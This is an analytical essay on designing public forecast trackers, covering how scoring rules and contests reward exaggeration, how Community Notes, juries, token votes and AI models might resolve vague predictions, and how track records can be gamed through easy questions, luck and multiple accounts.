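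A social platform may not need the lottery, however, because it can divide extra views among forecasters. Witkowski and colleagues draw lots because they have only one prize to give. In the example, a platform could give the forecaster who honestly says 80% an average of 50.5% of a block of extra views. This keeps people honest as long as each additional thousand views is worth about as much to them as the last.

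The platform has to use the formula, though. Witkowski and colleagues warn against the more obvious method of dividing the reward in proportion to people's scores. Suppose the two forecasters above receive views in proportion to R. The one who believes the event has an 80% chance can expect 52.5% of the views by saying 80% and 52.9% by saying 70%. A given gain in score adds more to a forecaster's share when the rival has scored badly, which happens when the event doesn't occur, so leaning towards that outcome raises the expected share.

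### Contests over many questions

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that forecasters' tricks can still work in one situation however many questions there are, but mostly stop working in another once there are enough. Organisers often assume that enough questions will stop them in general.

Competition can lead a forecaster who is far better than the rest to understate their confidence. For example, an expert might know the true probability of every event while the rivals know nothing and say 50%. If the true probabilities are all 90% or 10%, the expert has a better chance of beating the rivals by saying 70% or 30%. An honest expert wins only if the likelier outcome happens in more than 70% of cases, but an expert who gives the cautious forecasts needs it in just over 60%. The cautious forecasts earn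 a worse average score but protect the lead, as MacKay did when he was ahead in his football tournament.

The gain is tiny when the expert would almost certainly have won anyway, but it can be much larger in a closer contest. Suppose there are 100 unrelated events, the likelier outcome of each has a 60% chance, and the rivals always forecast 50%.

| What the expert says about the likelier outcome | How often it has to happen for the expert to win | Chance of winning |
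|---|---|---|
| 60%, the honest forecast | 56 times, or 55 for a tie | 84.5% |
| 55% | 53 times | 93.6% |
| 51% | 51 times | 97.3% |

The best-informed forecaster has a reason to reveal almost nothing. Forecasters who are far behind have the opposite incentive, as in MacKay's tournaments.

Monroe and colleagues find that two forecasters will be approximately honest if they are evenly matched and each is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. In that case, more questions help. The researchers prove a limit on how far either forecaster will stray from honesty. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many. But over a very long contest, even a small difference in skill puts one forecaster clearly ahead, and the two are no longer evenly matched.

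Monroe and colleagues expect that in real contests a group of good forecasters will still exaggerate, because each has to beat the luckiest of the others. They suggest revealing less on the leaderboard, so that people don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind. That would conflict with a tracker's purpose of publishing records. A tracker could instead publish everyone's score and attach no reward to rank, though people may still compete for first place out of pride. Monroe and colleagues also suspect that the ordinary contest usually picks one of the best forecasters in the end. If so, readers could be more confident that the winner is skilled than that the winner's published probabilities are accurate, since those may be exaggerated.

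Srinivasan and colleagues argue that contests reward risk-taking mostly because outcomes are noisy. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier score of 0.88 (lower is better), while one who said 60% gets 0.16. Their proposal, WOMAC (short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), compares each forecast with those of the best other forecasters instead of with the outcome. For each person and question, it finds the other people who did best on the remaining questions, averages their answers to this one, and measures the squared difference between that average and the person's forecast. If the best forecasters averaged 4%, the 6% forecast scores 0.0004 and the 60% forecast scores 0.31.

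WOMAC was tested on the 1,683 entrants who answered all 50 questions in a 2023 contest run by Astral Codex Ten, and on 304 people from a US government forecasting programme. In both groups, people's WOMAC scores on some questions predicted their ordinary scores on other questions better than their ordinary scores on the first set did. WOMAC could therefore help a tracker separate skill from luck sooner, which seems valuable given CXO's two-year rule of thumb.

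The evidence on honesty is weaker. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, people would forecast honestly in a contest that scored them against the true probabilities. They haven't proved this for WOMAC, which only estimates those probabilities, and we can't tell from old data how people would behave under new rules.

WOMAC would also penalize lone dissenters heavily. If the best forecasters say 10%, one person says 90%, and the event happens, the dissenter gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 but a WOMAC score of 0.64. Over many questions that may be fair, since most lone dissenters are wrong. But a public tracker exists partly to find people like Wegener, who are right when respected people are not. WOMAC also needs many people to answer the same questions, which pundits seldom do.

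### Why views can't set the weight

Raemon and others want accurate forecasts to count for more if people cared about them, and the obvious way to do this is to multiply each forecast's score by its number of views. Suppose skill is 0.25 minus the Brier score, so that always saying 50% earns nothing, and that posts expressing certainty get ten times as many views as posts that give a probability.

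A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and says so expects a Brier score of 0.16, which is a skill of 0.09 relative to always saying 50%. Claiming 100% instead gives an expected Brier score of 0.20 and a skill of only 0.05. But if the reward is skill multiplied by views, and claiming certainty attracts ten times the views, the expected reward for exaggerating is 0.50, more than five times the reward for honesty. Exaggerating has the higher expected reward whenever it attracts more than 1.8 times the views.

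Now suppose that a forecast of q gets w(q) views. Someone who believes p can expect a reward of

w(q) × [(p − ½)² − (q − p)²]

The first term in the brackets is the skill of an honest forecast, and the second is the Brier score's penalty for misstating a belief, which is tiny for small exaggerations. Saying 82% while believing 80% reduces skill from 0.09 to 0.0896, or by about 0.4%. If the extra confidence brings in even 1% more views, exaggerating is the better choice. The same argument works for any belief other than 50% and any slope in w, however gentle, so honesty is always the best choice only if w is flat.

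So a weight based on views is safe only if it doesn't depend on the number the forecaster states. (Strictly, a platform could use one fixed weight for all forecasts above 50% and another for all those below, because nobody gains by crossing over. It would have little reason to.)

Weighting a forecast by views of the post fails this test, because readers respond to the number in it. Weighting by the account's usual audience also fails, though less obviously. That audience depends on the account's earlier forecasts, so a pundit could exaggerate this year to give next year's forecasts more weight. A safe weight would be the number of people who asked to follow the question before anyone answered it. Attention can therefore decide which questions a tracker asks and how much each one counts, but it must not set the reward for a particular answer.

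Adding up penalties instead of rewards doesn't solve the problem. If a platform multiplies each Brier score by views and ranks the lowest total first, forecasters benefit from getting fewer views. A pundit who believes an event is 80% likely expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying so and 0.20 for saying 60%, before views are counted. If the duller 60% forecast attracts half as many views, its expected penalty falls to 0.10 relative to the honest forecast's 0.16.

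Even with a safe weight, confident posts will go on attracting attention of their own, and the platform's reward has to compete with that. Suppose each extra percentage point of confidence brings a pundit 100 more views, and the platform adds a bonus of B views multiplied by skill. The best forecast is then too high by

10,000 / 2B

If the bonus B is 100,000, a pundit who believes 80% will say 85%. If B is 10,000, the pundit will claim certainty. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Sempere's small boost may barely change what people say. A platform could use its own data to estimate how much confidence raises views, then set the bonus to match.

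### Famous for one correct call

Rewarding spectacular successes also attracts the wrong forecasters. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern, Fang's university, explains that extreme outcomes are so rare that people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a hint often do.

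Suppose that 10 out of 100 commentators predict a crash every year, and that each of the other 90 has a one in thirty chance of seeing a real crash coming. When a crash arrives, about 13 commentators will have predicted it, 10 of whom predict one every year.

Denrell and Fang found the pattern in two laboratory experiments and in The Wall Street Journal's surveys of economists. In an interview on Marotta On Money, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2020), one of the researchers said that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts had the worst overall record by far. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of a forecaster called Sohn, who ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before a celebrated success.

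The reason for these poor records is less certain. In the interview, the researcher said they chose the Journal's data because those economists had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce studied the same newspaper's panel and found signs that some economists gained from making unusual forecasts. Some of the extreme forecasters may therefore have held reasonable views privately and published bolder ones.

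A complete record is the remedy in both cases because it includes the false alarms. Suppose a crash happens one year in twenty, and a tracker scores everyone against a community forecast of 5% each year. Someone who says 95% every year gains 0.90 points in the year of the crash and loses 0.90 in each of the other nineteen, for a total of −16.2. Extra credit for boldness, which PunditTracker gave, is safe only if bold misses are penalised this heavily.

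### Confidence as a habit

All these remedies depend on forecasters responding to incentives. Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* gives evidence that advisers may keep exaggerating even when it works against them. In the first of four experiments, 216 people predicted whether each of ten shares would end up above a given price, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Half made their predictions privately. The others acted as advisers, whose confidence was shown to a partner who could then pay to see the prediction. Each time the partner did so, the adviser received a ticket in a $50 draw.

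The adviser's partner was really an algorithm based on other people's choices. After a wrong prediction, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of the partner buying again by 5%. After a correct one, extra confidence made no difference. Advisers learned after every round whether they had been right and whether the partner had bought, so they could have worked out that expressing less confidence would lead to more sales.

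In one experiment, advisers and people who predicted privately were, on average, 81% confident and right 53% of the time. The advisers were about three points more confident than the private group, and the gap remained in the tenth round. After mistakes, the private group became a little less overconfident and the advisers did not change, though the difference between these reactions was only borderline significant. In Van Zant's later experiments, people deliberately overstated their confidence when they expected others to judge their competence and stood to benefit from looking competent.

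Three points is a small effect, and ten rounds of noisy feedback may not be enough to change a habit. Pundits would have years, and a published score is a clearer signal than an occasional lost customer. A platform could also reduce the temptation by hiding forecasts from the audience when they are made. Althaus and Kokotajlo's rule that answers stay secret until the question resolves would do this, although they proposed it to prevent copying. The drawback is that readers don't see individual forecasts while they are still useful. Showing only the community's combined forecast in the meantime would be a reasonable compromise.

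### Paying people to post

Cryptocurrency businesses known as "InfoFi", short for information finance, ran apps that rewarded people for posting on X. On 15 January 2026 X banned such apps under its rules for outside developers and cut off their access to its systems. According to The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies to ban InfoFi crypto* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed them for "a tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". In a post that ForkLog (2026) also quotes, Bier said he expected users' feeds to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore".

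Kaito was one of the largest of these businesses. Its cryptocurrency token fell by more than 14%, and it announced that it would close its paid leaderboards, according to Unchained's *X bans incentivized posting apps prompting shakeup in crypto engagement platforms*. Some paid posting on X continued after the ban. Polymarket, for example, was openly paying people to repost its content that October.

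Bier objected to payment for posting. A tracker that pays for accuracy would be harder to exploit with junk, but it could still attract bots if it used a fixed baseline. A program that copied a good AI forecast onto thousands of easy questions would get positive skill scores on nearly all of them. Measuring people against the community, as Althaus and Kokotajlo suggest, would remove most of that income.

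The new rule may also limit who can offer a reward. Bier's wording covers apps that reward users for posting on X, so it would probably prohibit an outside tracker that paid money or tokens for forecasts posted there, but allow a browser extension that only displayed scores.

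## Who decides whether a vague prediction came true

A browser extension that only displayed scores would still need someone to judge each forecast, and most of the predictions people post are hard to judge. Suppose that in the spring of 2026 a commentator posted, "Peace with Iran is coming soon." The post gives no date or probability, and "peace" could mean a ceasefire, a signed agreement or a lasting end to hostilities. In mid-June the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route. The commentator's admirers and critics could reasonably disagree about whether this made the prediction right.

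### Rules written in advance

A strict tracker would score the post only after somebody had rewritten it, for example as "The US and Iran will agree to end hostilities permanently by 30 June 2026." Polymarket had a similar contract that required a "permanent" end to hostilities, and traders couldn't agree whether an interim agreement was enough (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

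Other professional question writers have similar trouble. Metaculus has cancelled about 8% of its questions without a result, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

A tracker that rewords a vague post can change whether the prediction is judged correct. If a commentator writes that a war will end and means a ceasefire, a tracker that adds "permanently" may turn a fairly good prediction into a bad one. The new wording is fair only if the commentator accepts it, and someone who has already posted has little reason to do so.

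### Juries and authors

A jury could read the original post and decide whether its prediction came true. Sempere's *Incorporate keeping track of accuracy into X (previously Twitter)* suggests starting with a few randomly chosen users. Anyone who strongly disagreed with their decision could pay, or spend one of a few "appeals" tokens, to send the case to a larger jury.

If 60% of users think the interim agreement counts as peace, a jury of five that decides by majority will agree with them about 68% of the time, and a jury of 51 about 93% of the time. So appeals make the result depend less on luck, but they don't reduce bias. If most of the 60% hold that view only because they support the president, a larger jury will just reproduce their bias more reliably. Sempere's other option, a jury of trusted members, works only if both sides trust the same people.

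The commentator could also rule on the post personally, as people who write questions on Manifold do. In *Predictions on X to improve information*, Young guesses that about 99.9% of Manifold's rulings work, and that Manifold corrects the rest. Young also suggests that results may be worse on X, because traders on Manifold tend to avoid badly worded questions, while a question attached to a popular post would attract people however badly it was worded.

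Letting authors decide whether their own predictions came true can distort the forecasts too. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, somebody noticed that Manifold gave Donald Trump a 17% chance of being president the following month, though almost nobody believed it. One participant blamed the site's rule that authors decide the outcome. If traders think an event has a 1% chance of happening and a 16% chance of being wrongly ruled to have happened, the fair price is about 17%. A pundit would have an even stronger motive to rule generously, because the result would go on their own record.

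### Paying people to agree

Polymarket lets holders of a crypto token called UMA settle disputed contracts. Sempere calls such schemes a "Keynesian Beauty Contest" because they reward judges for agreeing with most other judges. The name comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper competition in which readers won by picking the faces that most other readers would pick.

Suppose a voter gains one token for siding with the majority and loses one for opposing it. The voter is sure that an interim agreement doesn't count as permanent peace, but sees a 70% chance that most other voters will say it does. Voting with them brings an expected gain of 0.4 tokens (0.7 − 0.3), while voting honestly brings an expected loss of 0.4. The voter's reading of the contract matters only as a clue to how others will read it. Sempere is wary of such votes because they discourage correct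 rulings when the truth is unpopular.

Most contracts probably avoid this problem, because when the answer is obvious, the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. The incentive is worst for the few contracts whose meaning is in doubt. In the Iran dispute, Dina reports, nine token holders controlled half of the voting power, so a small holder would have done best to guess what those nine wanted. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit alleged in July that Polymarket's way of establishing the truth can be manipulated.

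Smith (2026) reports in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* that by October Polymarket was testing new contracts with "modular oracles". An oracle is whatever supplies a contract with the outcome, so different markets may eventually use different methods of determining outcomes.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Under Raemon's proposal, a language model would rule on the commentator's post first, and users would vote if the ruling was contentious. A model could easily find the June announcement, but the voters would probably have to decide whether an interim agreement amounts to peace. A simple majority vote would have the same bias as a large jury. Community Notes instead looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

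X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the calculation. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the main formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is how favourably people rate notes in general, and i_u is how much more or less generous than average this rater is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f_u and f_n, each a single number. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. Finally, i_n is the note's helpfulness after adjusting for the raters' generosity and viewpoints.

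The program has no data on which raters are on the left or the right. Every hour, it recalculates the values that best reproduce all the ratings. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint scores still line up closely with politics, with negative numbers for left-leaning raters. X shows a note if its own term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

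Suppose 80 raters with a viewpoint of +1 and 20 with a viewpoint of −1 rate two notes. All the raters have average generosity, and μ is 0.2.

| | "Helpful" ratings from the 80 | "Helpful" ratings from the 20 | "Helpful" ratings overall | Note's own term | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| Second note | 75% | 65% | 73% | 0.50 | 0.05 | Yes |

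For the first note, 0.2 + i_n + f_n must equal 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n must equal 0, so the note's own term, i_n, is 0.30 and its viewpoint term, f_n, is 0.50. More people found the first note helpful, but the formula attributes much of its support to partisanship.

Real scores are lower than these because the program penalises large values, and it penalises a note's own term five times as heavily as its viewpoint. Laprevotte shows that this is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. If k people rate a note, and their ratings average x after allowing for generosity and viewpoint, then

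i_n ≈ x × k / (k + 9)

The second note has an x of 0.5. With 20 ratings it would score only 0.34, and it needs 36 to reach the threshold.

Oddly, a "helpful" rating can count against a note. If someone gives notes about 0.7 on average, their "helpful" rating is only 0.3 above their usual. The note needs an average of 0.40, so that rating can push a note that has just qualified back below the threshold.

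### Rating an outcome instead of a note

X designed the formula for corrections, and X's users disagree about whether a failed prediction needs one. Birdwatch Archive (2023), named after an earlier version of Community Notes, preserves a note whose author told others to wait until a prediction "pans out" before adding information. In a record from a year later, a user complains that notes under a failed prediction were "a clear abuse of community notes". One rater found this complaint helpful, while another, in a separate record, did not. So at least some users think it is unfair to hold people to their predictions at all.

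A missing ruling also matters more than a missing note. X shows only about 9% of proposed notes, and Meta reports 6% for its own version, according to Laprevotte. Readers lose a little context when a doubtful note stays hidden, but a forecast without a ruling leaves a gap in the forecaster's record, and those gaps won't be random.

Suppose a pundit makes ten forecasts about uncontroversial subjects, of which nine come true, and ten about party politics, of which three come true. If raters agree on all of the first group and none of the second, and the record leaves out disputed forecasts, it will show 90% accuracy instead of 60%. This could happen without a conspiracy if the pundit's followers kept believing that the failed forecasts had nearly come true.

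The thresholds cause a smaller problem. A note counts as unhelpful only if its own term is −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). With μ at 0.2, and before the penalties, ratings in both camps would have to average at least 0.6 for a forecast to be marked true, but no more than 0.12 for it to be marked false. Confirming a success would therefore take 60% agreement, and confirming a failure 88%. A tracker could fix this by asking people to rate "it happened" and "it didn't happen" separately, with the same threshold for each.

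It may also struggle to find enough voters. Laprevotte looked at notes that had passed every check except the 0.40 threshold, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Of the notes at least 180 days old, 44% got no more ratings after the first day. People would presumably be even less interested in ruling on a post two years after it was popular.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a Community Note on X if, in both camps of raters, it has no less support and no more opposition than several notes that X has already shown. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X hadn't, and a sample of raters found them about as good as the notes that only X published. A forecast tracker could use a similar rule to decide whether a vague prediction came true, once it had enough past rulings for comparison.

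Even with enough voters, both camps might accept a popular mistake, and if one camp refuses to accept a plain fact, the formula will leave it unsettled. X also uses just one dimension for viewpoints, to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains. People on the right who disagree with one another about Iran could therefore look like a single camp, and the formula might miss the disagreement that matters.

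Raemon's list of evidence would help here. Both sides could probably agree that the two governments announced an interim agreement, even if they never agreed to call it peace. Readers would find the list useful while the verdict remained open.

### Raters who learn to conform

X also scores the raters, and since September 2022 a contributor's right to write notes has depended partly on how often their ratings match the final verdict. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found signs that this rule made people conform. The share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre.

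Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between a rater's ideological match with a note and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. After the change, controversial subjects received fewer notes than other subjects, although independent opinions matter most on controversial ones.

Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022. The cause of the change is uncertain because Elon Musk bought Twitter later that month, which could have changed who rated notes and how. They found that existing raters changed more than newcomers, as one would expect if the rule had changed people's behaviour, but existing raters may also have reacted more strongly to the new owner.

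Whatever caused the shift, a tracker would be unwise to copy the rule, because it has the same flaw as the token vote. Raters who correctly said that an interim agreement isn't permanent peace would lose influence if most others disagreed. Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, after adjusting for their usual generosity and viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority.

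### What AI models can settle

Voters wouldn't need to rule on every forecast if a model could resolve the clear ones. Bosse and colleagues built a system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. AI agents used news articles and company forecasts to draft 14,073 questions with precise criteria, then discarded any that other agents considered ambiguous, uninteresting or hard to check. That left 1,499 about the last months of 2025.

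In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers to the 1,499 questions. They disagreed on 131, which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 settled. An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the questions by hand and found two rulings that were the opposite of the correct answer and two on questions that should have been annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, roughly half the rate at Metaculus.

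The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with help from AI, so checking all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours, or eight working weeks. A platform with millions of forecasts could not check them all this way, so some errors would remain. If a forecaster gives 90% to something that happens, the Brier score should be 0.01, but a mistaken ruling makes it 0.81. In a record of 20 forecasts, one such mistake would worsen a true average of 0.15 to 0.19, which is a good reason to let people appeal.

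The agents had difficulty with databases that require the user to fill in a search form, and with proving that something obscure had not happened. The Gemini agents were wrong about whether the US Treasury had added at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, because finding no news about such names doesn't mean that none were added. Gemini 3 Pro also tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Newer, stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes.

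The 4.9% figure still makes the system look better at judging pundits than it is, because nearly nine-tenths of the drafts never reached it. A prediction such as "Peace with Iran is coming soon" would have failed the first check for ambiguity.

*Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) describes a test on predictions as vague as that. In December 2025, Karpathy gave ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking every front-page article from Hacker News in December 2015, with its comments. He asked the model to say what had happened since, pick the most prescient and most mistaken comments, and grade individual users from A+ to F. The 930 queries took around an hour and cost about $58, or about six cents an article. Earlier trackers had left vague forecasts out, so this was a large gain in coverage.

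Karpathy enjoyed reading some of the results but didn't compare them with human grades, so nobody knows how often the model was wrong. The grades also don't measure forecasting alone, so a sensible comment that predicted little could get a higher grade than a risky one that was mostly right. The highest-ranked user in Karpathy's *Hall of Fame* averages 3.83, an A−, over 25 grades. The model gave one of those comments an A+ for being "clear-eyed" about the programming languages Go and Rust, which sounds more like praise for good analysis than a judgement about whether a prediction came true.

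### Models that write and people who vote

Li and Bakker tested whether readers would accept evidence that a model had put together. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI system wrote 1,614 notes that X labelled as AI-written. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts.

On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X published 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, but the AI usually started later because X let it write only after enough users had flagged a post. As a result, a typical AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for a typical human note.

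Li and Bakker made the comparison fairer by recalculating the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. The AI did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It might therefore be good at finding evidence for a ruling on unemployment figures, but less useful for deciding what counts as peace.

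On Community Notes, people still decide which AI-written notes X shows. Raemon's design would instead let the model's ruling stand unless users contested it.

### Agreeing on the meaning first

One reader of Raemon's proposal thought the vote would come too late and wanted users to settle a forecast's meaning while it was still open. The reader argued that people seldom reason from an event to a conclusion they dislike, but may accept that conclusion if they agreed beforehand what would count. Raemon replied that this missed the point of the design, which was to do without resolution criteria.

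*Predictions on X to improve information* describes how an early vote might work. Users would be asked about a possible event, "If this happened would the question clearly resolve true?" Betting would open only if people with different views agreed. The paper calls this safer but slower.

The Iran contract suggests that agreeing on the wording isn't enough to prevent a dispute. Its traders had all accepted the word "permanent" by buying the contract, but they still disagreed when the interim agreement arrived. The question in Young's paper is better because it is about events rather than definitions. If someone had asked the traders in advance whether a deal to reopen the strait would count, the dispute might never have happened, but someone would have had to think of that case first.

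Settling a prediction's meaning early also makes the forecaster's probability easier to interpret. Suppose the commentator sees an 80% chance of a ceasefire and a 20% chance of a permanent settlement, and expects voters to be equally likely to choose either meaning. The best forecast is 50% (half of 80% plus half of 20%), which doesn't match the commentator's opinion about either event.

A model could do most of the clarifying that ordinary users would refuse to do. When a commentator posts a vague prediction, the model could offer two or three precise versions, and the commentator could pick one and add a probability. The low annulment rate in Bosse and colleagues' system suggests that models can write clear criteria, but not that commentators would choose to use them. A platform could test the reader's claim by letting some users vote on the prediction's meaning before the event and others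 only afterwards, then asking the losing side in each group whether the ruling was fair.

### Verdicts with consequences

Once a ruling affects how many people see a pundit's posts, the pundit's supporters have a reason to fight it. Under the Community Notes formula they can't easily force a verdict through, because they need the other camp's votes, but blocking one is much easier. If 90% of raters in each of the camps above, the 80 and the 20, would honestly say that a forecast had failed, the ruling would score 0.70 before penalties. If 14 of the 20 organised to vote against it whatever the facts, its score would fall to about 0.39, so 14 of the 100 raters could block a ruling that nearly everyone believed. Simulations that Laprevotte cites similarly found that a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the notes it targeted.

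The decision is still political when a language model makes it, because the platform's owner chooses the model and writes its instructions. Meta's *Community Notes*, a policy page updated in September 2026, repeats the company's view that it shouldn't be one of "the arbiters of truth" and leaves decisions about notes to users. Yet Meta plans to let a language model decide outcomes in its forecasting app, Takes. That is unlikely to upset anyone while the questions are about quiz shows, but if the app began to settle arguments about elections or wars, Meta would be acting as the kind of arbiter it says it shouldn't be.

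Sempere advises X to launch quickly with any method it explains openly. That is reasonable if the tally only appears beside a user's name, since few people would organise to change it. It is riskier if X later uses the same rulings to decide whose posts to promote. People would then have more reason to try to influence the rulings, so a method that had worked before could start to fail, and the old rulings would already be part of everyone's record.

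## How a track record can be gamed, and rules against it

A record can mislead readers even if every forecast in it is honest and every ruling is correct. Its owner may have picked easy questions, got lucky, deleted the failures or copied a better forecaster. In *Incorporate keeping track of accuracy into X (previously Twitter)*, Sempere expects any tally to suffer from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to get worse once people aim at it. Rules can limit most of these problems, but they also tend to make a tracker less attractive to honest forecasters.

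### Easy questions

Raw Brier scores, where lower is better, favour people who stick to predictable events. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers only questions on which the likelier outcome has a 95% chance averages 0.0475 (0.95 × 0.05). An equally well calibrated forecaster who takes questions on which it has a 60% chance averages 0.24, about five times as high.

Comparing people on the same question removes most of this advantage. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a Peer score, which is the average gap between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on that question, multiplied by 100. If three people give an event probabilities of 90%, 60% and 50%, and it happens, they score about +50, −11 and −39. The scores add to zero, so nobody gains much from a question that everyone finds easy.

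Metaculus used to compare each person with the community's median forecast. The median is very hard to beat, so most people had negative scores, and Metaculus says many found this demoralising. Peer scores are less discouraging because they compare people with the average forecaster. But since the median beats most individuals, someone who copies it now earns points.

A forecaster's choice of questions still affects relative scores. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people. After subtracting the market's Brier score on each question, Dominus found that the average forecaster still did better where the price was near 50% than where it was near 0% or 100%. The difference was 0.035, twice the margin by which superforecasters beat the market. A tracker could compare people only on questions of similar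 uncertainty, but each comparison would then rest on fewer forecasts.

Forecasting later is also an advantage, because someone who forecasts an election the night before the vote knows far more than someone who did so in the spring. Cleaning the Glass' *Predict Scoring FAQ* describes a contest that scores each prediction against the crowd's view at the time the player made it. Metaculus instead averages a forecaster's score over the question's whole life, which rewards people who update often. Metaculus admits that someone with good judgement but little time can do badly. The contest's method suits pundits better, since they tend to post once and move on. But it also rewards speed, so a pundit who reads the news a minute before the crowd gets credit for it.

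Averaging scores over time has a less obvious flaw when questions can close early. Suppose a question asks whether something will happen within five years, and a forecaster sees a 20% chance of it in the first year and none after that. If it happens, the tracker averages only the first year. If it doesn't, the forecaster can say 0% for the next four years, which dilutes the first year's error. The opening forecast with the best expected score is then 56%, nearly three times what the forecaster believes. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time after an early answer as zero, so that each day has the same weight whatever happens. As a result, people who were right early get small scores, a common source of confusion that the Metaculus FAQ addresses.

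### Lucky records

There are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, so a person with 1,024 accounts can submit them all. One account will finish with a perfect record, and its owner can abandon the rest. Luck can also produce impressive records without fraud. If 1,000 people each made 100 yes-or-no forecasts by tossing a coin, about 28 would get at least 60 right.

This is why short records prove so little. Over 100 independent calls, the standard error of a coin-tosser's success rate is five percentage points, so a record of 60% is two standard errors above chance. More generally, if e is a forecaster's edge over a coin, telling the two apart at two standard errors takes about

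1 / e²

calls. That is 100 calls for someone who is right 60% of the time and 400 for someone who is right 55% of the time. Even these numbers are optimistic, because someone with a true rate of 60% will get fewer than 60 right out of 100 nearly half the time. Such a person needs about 200 calls for an 80% chance of passing the test.

Comparing forecasters with one another is just as slow. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, cites a simulation in which a forecaster with random errors beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. With more competitors, the organiser needs more questions. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, show that the number of events required to pick one of the best of n honest forecasters, to within a margin ε, is proportional to

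log(n) / ε²

Going from a thousand forecasters to a million therefore doubles the number of events, while halving the margin quadruples it.

These sums assume that the calls are unrelated, and political calls rarely are. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, frequent traders who bet on only one side of the 2024 US election won 59.6% of their positions, when the prices implied 51.0%. That looks like skill, but most of them had simply bought the winning side, which one election can't distinguish from luck. If the results of n forecasts have an average correlation of r, they are worth only about

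n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Fifty forecasts about one election with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three.

Jia and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, simulated Polymarket traders and found that when their test ignored links between events, between 12.5% and 39.4% of the accounts it identified as skilled were not. Allowing for the links cut this to between 0.4% and 0.6%. Metaculus makes a simpler correction by giving highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. The drawback for a pundit is that a hundred correct calls about one election would count for very little.

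### Minimum counts and identity checks

A tracker could refuse to rank anyone with too few forecasts, but the minimum it chooses matters a lot. When Metaculus ranked people by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. Metaculus then required 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40, so the higher minimum only changed which lucky people came first.

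Metaculus removed the sudden jump at the threshold by adding imaginary questions with a score of zero to each forecaster's record until it had at least 40 questions. Someone who averages +40 over ten questions is ranked as if they averaged +10, so newcomers have to wait for recognition. Because the ranking still uses an average, good forecasters may also avoid questions on which they expect to do only fairly well. Metaculus has considered letting people exclude a question from their average, as long as they decide before their first forecast on it.

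Requiring a longer track record makes it harder to fake skill by running many accounts, but doesn't prevent it. Guaranteeing one perfect record on 40 yes-or-no forecasts would take about a trillion accounts. But if 1,024 accounts guess at random, there is a 68% chance that at least one gets 30 or more right, which is an excellent record.

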